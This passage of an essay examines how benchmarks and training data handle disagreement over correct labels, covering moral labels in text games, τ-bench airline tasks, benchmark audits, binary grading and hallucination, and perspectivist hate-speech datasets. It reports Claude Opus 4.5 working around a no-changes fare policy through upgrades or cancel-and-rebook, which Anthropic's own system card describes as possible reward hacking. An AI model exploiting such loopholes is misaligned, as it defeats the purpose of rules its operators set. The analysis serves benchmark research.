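Pan and colleagues used language models to produce the labels and reported that the models did this better than human annotators. They measured accuracy against a smaller set of labels that combined several experts' judgements. A model can match these combined labels more closely than any one person does, but that doesn't show how many people would accept them.

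The finished labels don't record any disagreement. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes them as a degenerate probability distribution over labels for each scene and action, meaning that one label has all the probability. The power labels also involve a choice about what is bad. Mujtaba and colleagues count less power as better, and their formula for power doesn't depend on how an agent got its money. Wages and bribes of the same size would add the same amount to an agent's power, although a bribe might also count as an ethical violation.

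Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to maximise points and then tried to make them behave better without retraining. They trained classifiers to detect each type of harm, after discarding examples on which crowdworkers had not reached a consensus. The final probability of each action mixes the agent's preferences with the classifier's:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

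In this formula, $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. The results below are averages over ten games. Violations and power are measured relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
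| Half agent, half classifier | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Training for points raised violations by 62% over random play, so reward and the labels do conflict in these games. The conflict is smaller than that figure suggests, because Pan and colleagues' method, a penalty during training, removed most of the extra violations and kept 93% of the points. The half-and-half mixture had slightly fewer violations but lost nearly half the points.

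A different advantage of Mujtaba and colleagues' method is that a user can choose one type of harm and change the setting at any time. When the classifier for killing had full control, the killing score was 50, compared with 162 for the agent trained for points. Users with different values can therefore steer the same agent differently, but they still have to accept the benchmark's labels for which actions count as killing or deception.

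### The "first look" defence

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection that their labels represent one moral view. They write that the framework's judgements are not absolute or unchanging and that it is only "a first look at the overall behavior of agents". They think this first look is enough to expose serious faults in the rewards that games give. They strongly discourage using the labels in deployed systems, and they welcome other moral frameworks.

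The defence works well for that original purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs of the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. If other people accepted only 67% of those labels, the figure would still be about 11.5%. This adjustment is rough because agreement may differ for rewarded actions. But some examples are easy to judge, such as a game that awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely.

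The labels work less well for comparing agents. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare language models that were then among the most capable. It ran the models on the same 25 games and added up the severities of their harmful actions over 500 steps. These are some of the results for models that had the games' official hint booklets. Progress means the share of a game's essential puzzles and milestones that a model completed.

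| Model | Progress | Harm | Harm per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 | 0.51 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.7% | 7.0 | 0.91 |

Llama 4 Scout did the least total harm of all the models, but it made little progress, and relative to that progress it did the most harm of these five. The models were told to finish the game, with no mention of morals, so some harm was part of the task. In the 2021 study, the human experts' walkthroughs averaged 22.8 points of Immorality from start to finish, even though they contained few unnecessary immoral actions. GPT-5's score of 21.8 therefore doesn't show that it was needlessly cruel.

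Some of the harm was probably unnecessary, though. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue to 800 steps, its progress rose by less than 5 points while its harm rose from 21.8 to 34.7. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8 and its progress from 23.2% to 25.4%. A stuck model may start trying anything, including actions that hurt other characters.

The gap between Grok 4 and o3 is large enough that it might remain under a different set of labels. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 is only 0.3 points, less than the value of one rude remark per game, and could easily be due to chance because each model had only one run per game with hints. These totals also depend on severity, the part of the label on which the crowdworkers in 2022 agreed least with the source code.

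The annotators have already found the relevant lines of code, so better labels wouldn't require another six months of reading it. Collecting five people's judgements on all 3,712 annotations would take 18,560 answers, compared with the 1,050 that Ammanabrolu and colleagues collected for their check. If researchers kept every answer, they could train an agent with methods that learn from disagreement, and its score for entering the house in Zork could depend on how many people think it's burglary.

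## One correct outcome in training environments for tool-using models

A tool-using model is a language model that can also operate other software, such as an airline's booking system. Designers of environments for these models often put one label on a whole situation, whereas the annotators of the Infocom games put moral labels on single actions. People can disagree about how to treat a customer, just as they can about what to call a stool, but these designers decide in advance how a customer's request should end, and an agent passes only if it ends that way.

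### How τ-bench decides whether an agent passes

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark τ-bench in June 2024. An agent in τ-bench works for an online shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent doesn't receive.

In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and would accept cancelling the ticket and booking a new one if it can't be changed. The ticket is in basic economy, the cheapest class, and the policy doesn't allow changes to these tickets. But customers can cancel them within 24 hours of booking, and this customer booked about 21 hours ago. So the agent should cancel the ticket and book a new one.

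At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the annotated solution produces. The agent fails if they differ, for example because it charged the wrong card. Later versions work in much the same way. According to Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests from the UK government, in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the second version, the agent also has to make the right tool calls and may have to give the customer certain information.

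The designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy would allow only one outcome, which lets a program score the result. Sierra explains that each completed task in τ²-bench leaves "a measurable footprint" in the environment, so researchers can assess agents without subjective grading or a language model's opinion. The wording of the conversation hardly matters. An agent can be chatty or brief and ask its questions in any order, as long as the final state of the database is correct.

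One drawback is that an agent can sometimes pass without doing any work. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that refused every request without looking anything up would pass these tasks too, unless the test also checked what it told the customer.

### The upgrade that counted as a failure

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed some τ²-bench tasks by helping the customer. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives an example in which a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking to a later date. The policy doesn't allow changes to such a booking, and the model passes only if it refuses. But Claude Opus 4.5 noticed another rule, under which "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It planned to upgrade the customer to economy, for an extra charge,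 and then change the flights, which the policy allows for economy tickets.

The system card, a technical report Anthropic published with Opus 4.5, describes a second route. The model sometimes cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". Nobody had told it to look for such routes, and it kept finding them in several versions that Anthropic tested. When one simulated customer had to rebook after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

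The announcement presents the upgrade as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, and there is a good case for this. The policy permits both steps. The customer gets the flight they need, and the airline gets the difference in fare. An employee who knew the rules well might suggest the same thing.

The system card is less favourable, describing the upgrade as a way to reach "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Airlines can sell basic economy cheaply partly because the tickets are inflexible, and letting anyone avoid that restriction with a brief upgrade weakens it. The announcement also acknowledges that finding clever ways around constraints could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking, which means exploiting the letter of a rule or reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

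Both readings come from the same company, in documents about the same model, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The readings are easier to reconcile given what can happen after the flight change. A customer who keeps the economy ticket has paid for the flexibility they used. But according to the system card, the agent could also downgrade the ticket afterwards, and then the customer has changed a basic economy ticket after all. The database records the cabin, so a success test could accept the first ending and reject the second, while a test that accepts only refusal rejects both.

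The airline could also settle the question by stating the purpose of its policy. When Anthropic added a statement that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a modification, not just a direct one, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been filling a gap in the instructions rather than ignoring the airline's wishes. To use this fix, though, a company has to notice the gap before its customers do.

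Because this was a test, the harm was that a model that found a defensible solution got a lower score. In training, an agent that earned 1 for refusing and 0 for the upgrade would learn to stop offering upgrades, and might keep refusing even at an airline that sells them. Researchers do train agents in environments like this. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train agents that use tools while talking to users, and tests them on both versions of τ-bench.

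### Corrections to the airline tasks

Most of the known faults in τ-bench are simpler than the upgrade case. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual review of every airline and shop task, which found annotated solutions that broke the benchmark's own policy. One shop solution exchanged an item for the same item, which the policy forbids. One airline solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. These are wrong labels, like ImageNet's tigers in the "tiger cat" class. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

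They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions left out something the agent needed. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which counts as correct. A sensible agent would ask which card, but if the instructions don't specify one, the simulated customer has to make up an answer. The agent then has about an even chance of passing, whether it asks or guesses.

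Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version of τ-bench, and Anthropic corrected the airline section of τ²-bench. The table shows how the scores changed. The two groups of results use different corrections and test set-ups, so it makes sense to compare models only within each group.

| Corrected by | Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
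| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same score on the original tasks but differed by ten points on the corrected ones. GPT-5 rose from last of the three to first. It had originally trailed by six points, or three of the 50 tasks, so chance may have played a part in the original order, but chance can't easily explain GPT-5's gain of 34 points. The ranking stayed the same in the ObjectNav benchmark that Liu and colleagues corrected, but here a researcher choosing a model by its original score could have picked the wrong one.

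Anthropic had an interest in this result, because its corrections helped its newest model most. Its system card also gives that model's original score, 67.9%, in a footnote. The gain of about 18 points didn't come from closing loopholes alone, because the corrections covered several kinds of fault. Still, Anthropic submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers, and outside researchers have found faults on a similar scale. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems. The best score listed there was 58.8% on all 50 tasks, compared with 83.1% on the 26 tasks in Princeton's cleaned version.

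If both pages cover the same agents, the one with the best cleaned score can't have done well on the other 24 tasks. It passed about 0.831 × 26 = 21.6 of the clean tasks, and nobody passed more than 0.588 × 50 = 29.4 overall, so it passed at most

$$\frac{29.4 - 21.6}{24} \approx 33\%$$

of the flawed ones. Some of those tasks may also be harder, but an agent can hardly be expected to pass a task with a wrong answer key.

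Correcting the tasks hasn't settled what the airline's policy means. Anthropic treats cancelling and rebooking a basic economy ticket as a loophole. Cuadron and colleagues, in their summary of the policy for one task, recommend doing this when the ticket can't be changed. For another task, they list two acceptable ways to switch to a nonstop flight and cite a rule that begins with upgrading a basic economy ticket to economy.

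In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, the third version of its benchmark, which included users' fixes to the existing tasks. It also added tasks in which an agent has to find the relevant policies in a large collection of company documents. In one, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit, and the policies on the two requests interact. Sierra still judges the agent by the final state of the database.

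### Audits of other benchmarks

Other benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine of them, not including τ-bench. In a set of tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and gave no credit. When Xiao and Cai fixed only the scoring program, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another set, 27 of 300 reference answers were wrong because the program that produced them did not apply an instruction to enter zero instead of a negative number.

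These answers are clearly wrong, so correcting them is enough. In PolicyGuardBench, some labels contradict each other. Each case consists of a policy and a summary of what an agent did, with a label for whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of cases in which the policy and the summary were identical but the labels conflicted. In one version of the test set, 143 of the 11,545 cases belong to such groups. Any judge that gives identical cases the same answer would get at least 61 of them wrong, which is only about 0.5% of the test. The conflicts may come from careless labelling or from summaries that left out a relevant detail, but either way the conflicting labels are hard to defend as ground truth.

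Experts can also disagree about the correct answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) audited a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, and examined 30 columns whose reference answers appeared to be wrong. Two human experts agreed on the right interpretation of these columns only 57.8% of the time on average. The columns, which made up 1.2% of the total, were removed.

However, they deliberately kept another 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions because they think agents should be able to handle ambiguity. That is a reasonable goal, but if the test accepts only one reading and the agent can't ask anyone, the score measures whether its guess matches the annotator's. An agent that pointed out the ambiguity and explained its choice would score no higher than one that guessed silently.

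Faults like these can make a task look impossible. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks in a May 2026 update. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and misspecified instructions were among the main causes of the earlier failures.

### Why guessing pays

An agent may not know which outcome the annotator chose. Whether it should guess depends on how the test scores wrong answers and "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) analyse the usual rule, which they call binary grading. Under this rule, a response scores either 1 or 0, and "I don't know" always scores 0.

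Suppose a model thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected score for giving that answer is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and its expected score for "I don't know" is 0. At least one response must score 1, so the model always has some answer with a probability above zero, and giving the likeliest one is strictly better than abstaining. Even a model that is 95% sure it is wrong should answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at popular evaluations of language models and found that the vast majority use binary grading. They also point out that this grading gives no credit for expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification.

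A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model that is 60% confident can expect

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$$

from answering, and should say that it doesn't know. More generally, with a penalty of $k$, answering is worthwhile only when $p > k/(1+k)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. This is the same calculation as for the magazine on the floor.

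In a conversational environment such as τ-bench, an agent can ask the customer a question and still pass. The problem arises when the agent has to act or refuse. Suppose it is 60% sure that the policy lets it cancel a booking. A pass-or-fail test treats a wrongful cancellation and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, so cancelling gives the agent the better chance of passing. But a wrongful cancellation may lose the customer a seat that they can't get back, whereas another phone call can fix a wrongful refusal. The test therefore imposes a value judgment by weighting the two errors equally. If a wrongful cancellation were three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent would have to be at least 75% sure before it cancelled.

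### Training models to answer everything

If the scoring argument is right, models trained with binary rewards will stop admitting ignorance. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

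They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, someone has written consecutive positive numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the model has to identify the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem stated that the numbers start at 1. Without this information, many answers are possible, but a model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

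Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Training had taught it mathematics, but also its environment's convention that every question has an answer.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows the results for the same model.

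| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable competition problems refused | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% | 99% |
| School maths problems solved | 90% | 85% |
| Harder problems solved (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| American competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The remedy made the model solve fewer problems on some tests. It also worked less well for the smallest model, which refused only 4% of unanswerable word problems after the same treatment and needed 30% unanswerable problems in its training to refuse reliably. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable maths fell from 36% to 25%.

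The 99% for factual questions is impressive because the model had seen no unanswerable factual questions in this training, but the result doesn't show that the model can tell which factual questions it can answer. All the answerable questions in the main comparison were mathematical, so a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to anything except maths would also score close to 100%.

The remedy also depends on another single label: answerable or unanswerable. An AI model wrote the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300. After discussing their disagreements, they judged about 87% to be correct. Their agreement was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance agreement. With 10% of the training problems modified in this way, up to about 1.3% of all training problems could have rewarded the model for refusing a problem it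 could have solved.

Later work supports the finding that binary rewards encourage guessing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) treats the hallucination tax as established and rewards models for refusing unanswerable questions and for explaining what is missing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of the reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a reward with three values instead of two cut hallucinations by 19.1%.

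None of this work deals directly with situations that people interpret differently. *Abstain-R1* explicitly separates unanswerable questions from ambiguous ones. Anyone who checks the algebra in the blackboard problem will agree that a fact is missing, but there is no agreed reading of the rule in the basic economy ticket case. "I don't know" would be a poor reply to that customer. A better agent would explain the options and check with the airline.

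### Learning to ask

Checking is useful only if someone has the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gives an agent programming tasks with incomplete instructions and a user who can supply the missing information. The tasks are adapted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable. The agent can ask the user or work alone. The benchmark separately measures whether the agent notices that something is missing, asks a good question and uses the answer.

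The models were poor at telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they did interact with the user, they got important information and performed up to 74% better than when working alone. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a model that solved 20% of the tasks alone would solve about 35% with help. So the models were much better at using answers than at recognising when they needed them. You would expect this after training that rarely rewards questions, although the experiment doesn't test the cause. The benchmark first appeared in February 2025, and newer models may recognise gaps more reliably.

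An agent that asks about everything would annoy its users, as would a household robot that asks about every cup. To avoid this, *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train a model to ask about the kinds that matter most.

A simpler rule is to ask before doing anything that changes the database. Cuadron and colleagues tested this with a second model that describes each proposed change to the customer and waits for confirmation. Such changes made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps, so most steps went uninterrupted. On the corrected airline tasks, confirmation alone raised Qwen3-Thinking's score from 58.0% to 68.7%. The researchers had already filled the gaps in those tasks' instructions, so the simulated customer had better information to answer with. Confirmation is less likely to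 help with "the credit card" in the original version, where the simulated customer has no information about which card is meant either.

Asking the customer to confirm also wouldn't have settled the upgrade case, because the customer would have agreed at once and the objection was the airline's.

### Accepting more than one ending

A benchmark can keep its automatic scoring and still accept several outcomes. In some of their corrected tasks, Cuadron and colleagues replaced the single solution with a list of solutions. One new booking can now have either no checked bags or three free ones, because the policy allows both. Another can have 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. The program still only compares databases, so the scores are as repeatable as before.

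Writing the list takes work, because somebody has to decide which endings are acceptable for each task, and they can list only the endings they think of. A list for the basic economy task would probably have left out the upgrade, since, according to Anthropic, the benchmark's designers hadn't anticipated it. Every ending on the list also counts as equally good. For a customer with one suitcase, a booking with three bags and a booking with none may both pass, even though the difference matters to the customer.

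Graded rubrics can give partial credit instead. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, and the grader is often another language model that reads the whole conversation. When designers use the total score as a training reward, an agent can earn some reward for a good explanation even if its final action is wrong.

Suppose a rubric for the basic economy task gives 2 points for explaining the rule correctly, 2 for changing nothing without the customer's consent, 3 for solving the customer's problem and $w$ for respecting the purpose of the fare rule. If the grader thinks that the upgrade defeats that purpose, the two endings score

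$$\text{refusal: } 2 + 2 + 0 + w = 4 + w \qquad \text{upgrade: } 2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7$$

An agent trained on this rubric learns to refuse if $w$ is more than 3, and to offer the upgrade if it is less. The designers have at least written down how much they value the airline's purpose against the customer's problem, so other people can see the choice and object to it. But if the grader thinks that a customer who pays for economy has respected the rule's purpose, the upgrade scores $7 + w$ and beats refusing at any weight, so the outcome still depends on a disputed judgement, which the grader now makes.

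Using a model as the grader makes scores harder to reproduce. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, with its own model and different grading instructions, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. Those questions had definite answers, and graders will probably differ more about whether an agent respected the purpose of a rule. Grading every conversation with a model also costs more than comparing two databases, especially in training, which can involve very many episodes.

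Partial scoring can also reward the wrong behavior if the criteria are incomplete. In one office task that Xiao and Cai audited, an agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The scoring program checked only the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and these got full marks. An agent trained on this score could learn to calculate the totals without learning to judge whether the budget covers them.

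Designers could instead score an ending by the share of people who would accept it, as Housekeep does for places to put household objects. If seven in ten airline managers approved the upgrade, it would earn 0.7. This would raise the usual questions about pooling preferences, such as whether customers should also have a say. It would also require several people to judge each ending, whereas τ-bench records only one correct database for each task.

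## Datasets that keep annotators' disagreement

A dataset can keep every annotator's answer, so its users can decide later how to combine them. HS-Brexit, a set of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, keeps the answers of two groups of annotators who sometimes read the same tweet in opposite ways.

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, took their tweets from about 5 million posted with the hashtag #Brexit around the referendum in June 2016. Six volunteers judged whether each tweet contained hate speech. Three, the target group, were immigrants or students of Muslim background. The other three, the control group, were researchers with a Western background and experience of annotating text. Both groups had the same guidelines.

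Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement used for Housekeep, was 0.58 within the target group and 0.43 within the control group, but only 0.35 for all six people together. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the target group had marked hate speech and the control group had not. Carelessness is unlikely to produce splits that all go the same way. But with only three people in each group, the result is weak evidence about Muslims or researchers in general, and the control group's experience of annotation may also have affected its answers.

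Four invented tweets show what happens to such a split when someone merges the six answers:

| Tweet | Target group: "hate" | Control group: "hate" | Majority label | Soft label | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Tie | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Tie | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not hate | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Not hate | 0.33 | 0.10 |

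Leonardelli and colleagues broke ties at random, so chance would decide tweet A's label even though each group was unanimous. Tweet C becomes "not hate" although most of the target group disagrees. The soft label keeps the proportions but doesn't record who gave which answer, so it is the same for A and B, and for C and D.

The last column is a polarization index that Akhtar and colleagues use to find tweets like A. For yes-or-no answers and two groups, it comes to

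$$P = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}\,(1 - a), \qquad a = (2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of people who answered "hate". The agreement $a$ is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if they split evenly. $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agreement within each group, and $a$ is the agreement among all six. The index is high when each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with each other. It averaged 0.14 for hate speech with the real groups, and no other way of dividing the six people gave more than 0.09. The same volunteers also labelled stereotypes, and there another division scored slightly higher than the real one.

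Akhtar and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's majority labels. On a shared test set, the control group's classifier was more accurate than the target group's (88.1% against 84.5%). But its average recall over the two labels was only 51.8%, compared with 88.9% for the target group's classifier and 50% for a classifier that never labels a tweet as hateful. The test set had 168 tweets, of which probably only about 16 were hateful, so a few tweets could change these figures a lot.

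### From errors to perspectives

Researchers used to treat disagreement mainly as error. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumes that every item has one true label, then estimates that label together with each annotator's error rate. Xu and Jurgens describe the method as the foundation of many later models. The assumption makes sense if the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but for tweet A it implies that three of the six people were wrong.

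*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) summarises how this view changed. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the item rather than annotator error. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 and described how it affects data collection, training and evaluation. Valerio Basile, one of the creators of HS-Brexit, and his colleagues argued that evaluation should take disagreement into account instead of relying on one correct label.

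In 2023, Basile, Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner set out perspectivism as a general programme for machine learning. Sarumi and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects several answers per item but eventually merges them, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them separate through training and evaluation.

The Learning with Disagreements competitions gave researchers common tests. The 2021 edition covered text and images. Over 100 groups downloaded its data, but very few entered. The 2023 edition used HS-Brexit and three other datasets of offensive or abusive language, and 30 teams submitted predictions. Its main score compared the probability a model gave each label with the share of annotators who chose it. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the third edition also included the task of predicting each annotator's answer. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*,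 Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted these answers by giving language models example annotations, and found that combining the predictions produced competitive soft labels.

The choice of score can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where the team that ranked first when scored against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the share of annotators who chose each label.

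### Three kinds of model

The simplest way to train on disagreement is to use soft labels. A classifier would learn to give both tweet C and tweet D a probability of 0.33 for "hate".

A model can also have one output per annotator. The outputs share most of the network, but each learns from one person's answers, so for tweet A, three outputs could predict "hate" and three "not hate". Adding an annotator requires a new output and enough of that person's answers to train it.

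Models conditioned on the annotator scale better. They represent each person as a list of numbers $e$, learned from that person's answers, and combine it with a representation $h$ of the text:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}, \text{annotator}) = \text{softmax}(\phi(h, e))$$

Here $\phi$ is the part of the network that learns how people and texts interact, and softmax turns its output into probabilities. According to Xu and Jurgens, this method works for thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. In one version, called jury learning, the user picks a panel of annotators and the model predicts how that panel would vote.

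Information about the annotator helps a model most where annotators disagree most. Sarumi and colleagues report that adding an annotator's identity raised a model's F1 score from 68.6 to 77.6 on HS-Brexit. The score rose from 85.9 to 88.5 on ConvAbuse, a set of chatbot conversations on which annotators agree much more.

### Why sampled labels keep the shares

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would call a tweet hateful, and a model says "hate" with probability $q$. If training uses the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, the expected cross-entropy loss has the slope

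$$L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = p$, just as it was at 0.6 for the group that split 60/40. This works even with one answer per tweet, as long as the data contains many similar tweets and annotators are assigned to them at random.

Majority labels replace $p$ with the probability that most annotators say "hate". If a third of people would say so, three randomly chosen annotators produce that majority with probability

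$$3\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\left(\tfrac23\right) + \left(\tfrac13\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 0.26$$

and the model learns 26% instead of 33%. With 51 annotators, the probability is below 1%. Paying for more answers and then taking the majority therefore gives the model less information about the minority.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues made the same argument for images in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They showed that majority labels are the best training target only if nobody would ever choose another category. They built CIFAR-10H to test the alternative, collecting labels from about 51 people for each of 10,000 tiny photographs from a standard dataset with ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck.

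Eight types of image classifier were each trained twice, once with the original labels and once with the share of annotators who chose each label. On new images from the same source, training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less typical images, such as gazelles that counted as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Classifiers trained on the shares were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

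### Later results

The human answers in CIFAR-10H may also have corrected some wrong labels, which would raise accuracy even if the proportions of answers gave no benefit. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated these effects using images of single digits. About six people per image answered yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9. For roughly 3% of the handwritten images, their majority answer differed from the original label.

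Pavlovic and colleagues then trained some networks on the new majority labels and others on the new shares, so corrected labels couldn't explain a difference between the two. The best of their three small networks scored 69.8% with majority labels and about 74% with shares on handwritten digits that people disagreed about. They consider the accuracy gain real but think better calibration on difficult images is more important, meaning that the network's probabilities come closer to how people divide.

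*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compares soft labels with majority labels on texts labelled for hate speech, abuse, irony and political stance. In every comparison, the soft-label models came closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label. On hate speech, the models trained on majority labels had learned almost nothing. Their macro-F1, a score that weights both labels equally, was about 48, and a model that never answers "hate" would get 47.8 on this test. Soft labels raised the score to more than 71, but the size of that gain partly reflects the weak baseline. On irony, soft labels lowered one model's accuracy from 79.1% to 74.4%.

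In November 2026, Bazaid and Zubiaga made a more detailed comparison using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist, and they split two to one on 34% of them. Scoring the annotators against the majority would therefore count about 11% of their judgments as wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and language models trained on the majority labels misclassified 30% to 45% of the contested comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of two trained Arabic models had similar macro-F1 scores, 0.80 and 0.77, but made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were mostly comments it called sexist when the majority hadn't. Many of these were religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators usually didn't label sexist. The trained models more often missed sexism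 that was implicit or sounded kind.

Which of them looks better can depend on who labelled the data. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half the comments sexist, but only 73% of the time with the third, who used the label less often.

Training on soft labels or individual answers left macro-F1 almost unchanged. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' answers on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, as you would expect if the model became less certain about everything. None of the models reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about. The best scored 0.67 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, and a simple word-counting model scored about 0.6. A moderation team couldn't yet rely on these models to send only disputed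 comments to human reviewers.

### Whose answers are hard to predict

A model may still learn a dissenter's answers poorly even when the dataset keeps them. In October 2026, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including HS-Brexit, in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* The algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with other annotators. When a person's disagreement was one standard deviation higher, the squared error rose by 2.5% of its maximum. For a model that answers only yes or no, this means about 2.5 more mistakes per 100 predictions.

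The number of items a person had labelled made no significant difference, which surprised Lowmanstone and colleagues. If that holds generally, collecting more answers from dissenters may not help much. But the study only compared existing annotators, without adding or removing data. It also can't show whether dissenters have consistent views that the algorithms miss or are less consistent, which would make them harder for any model to predict.

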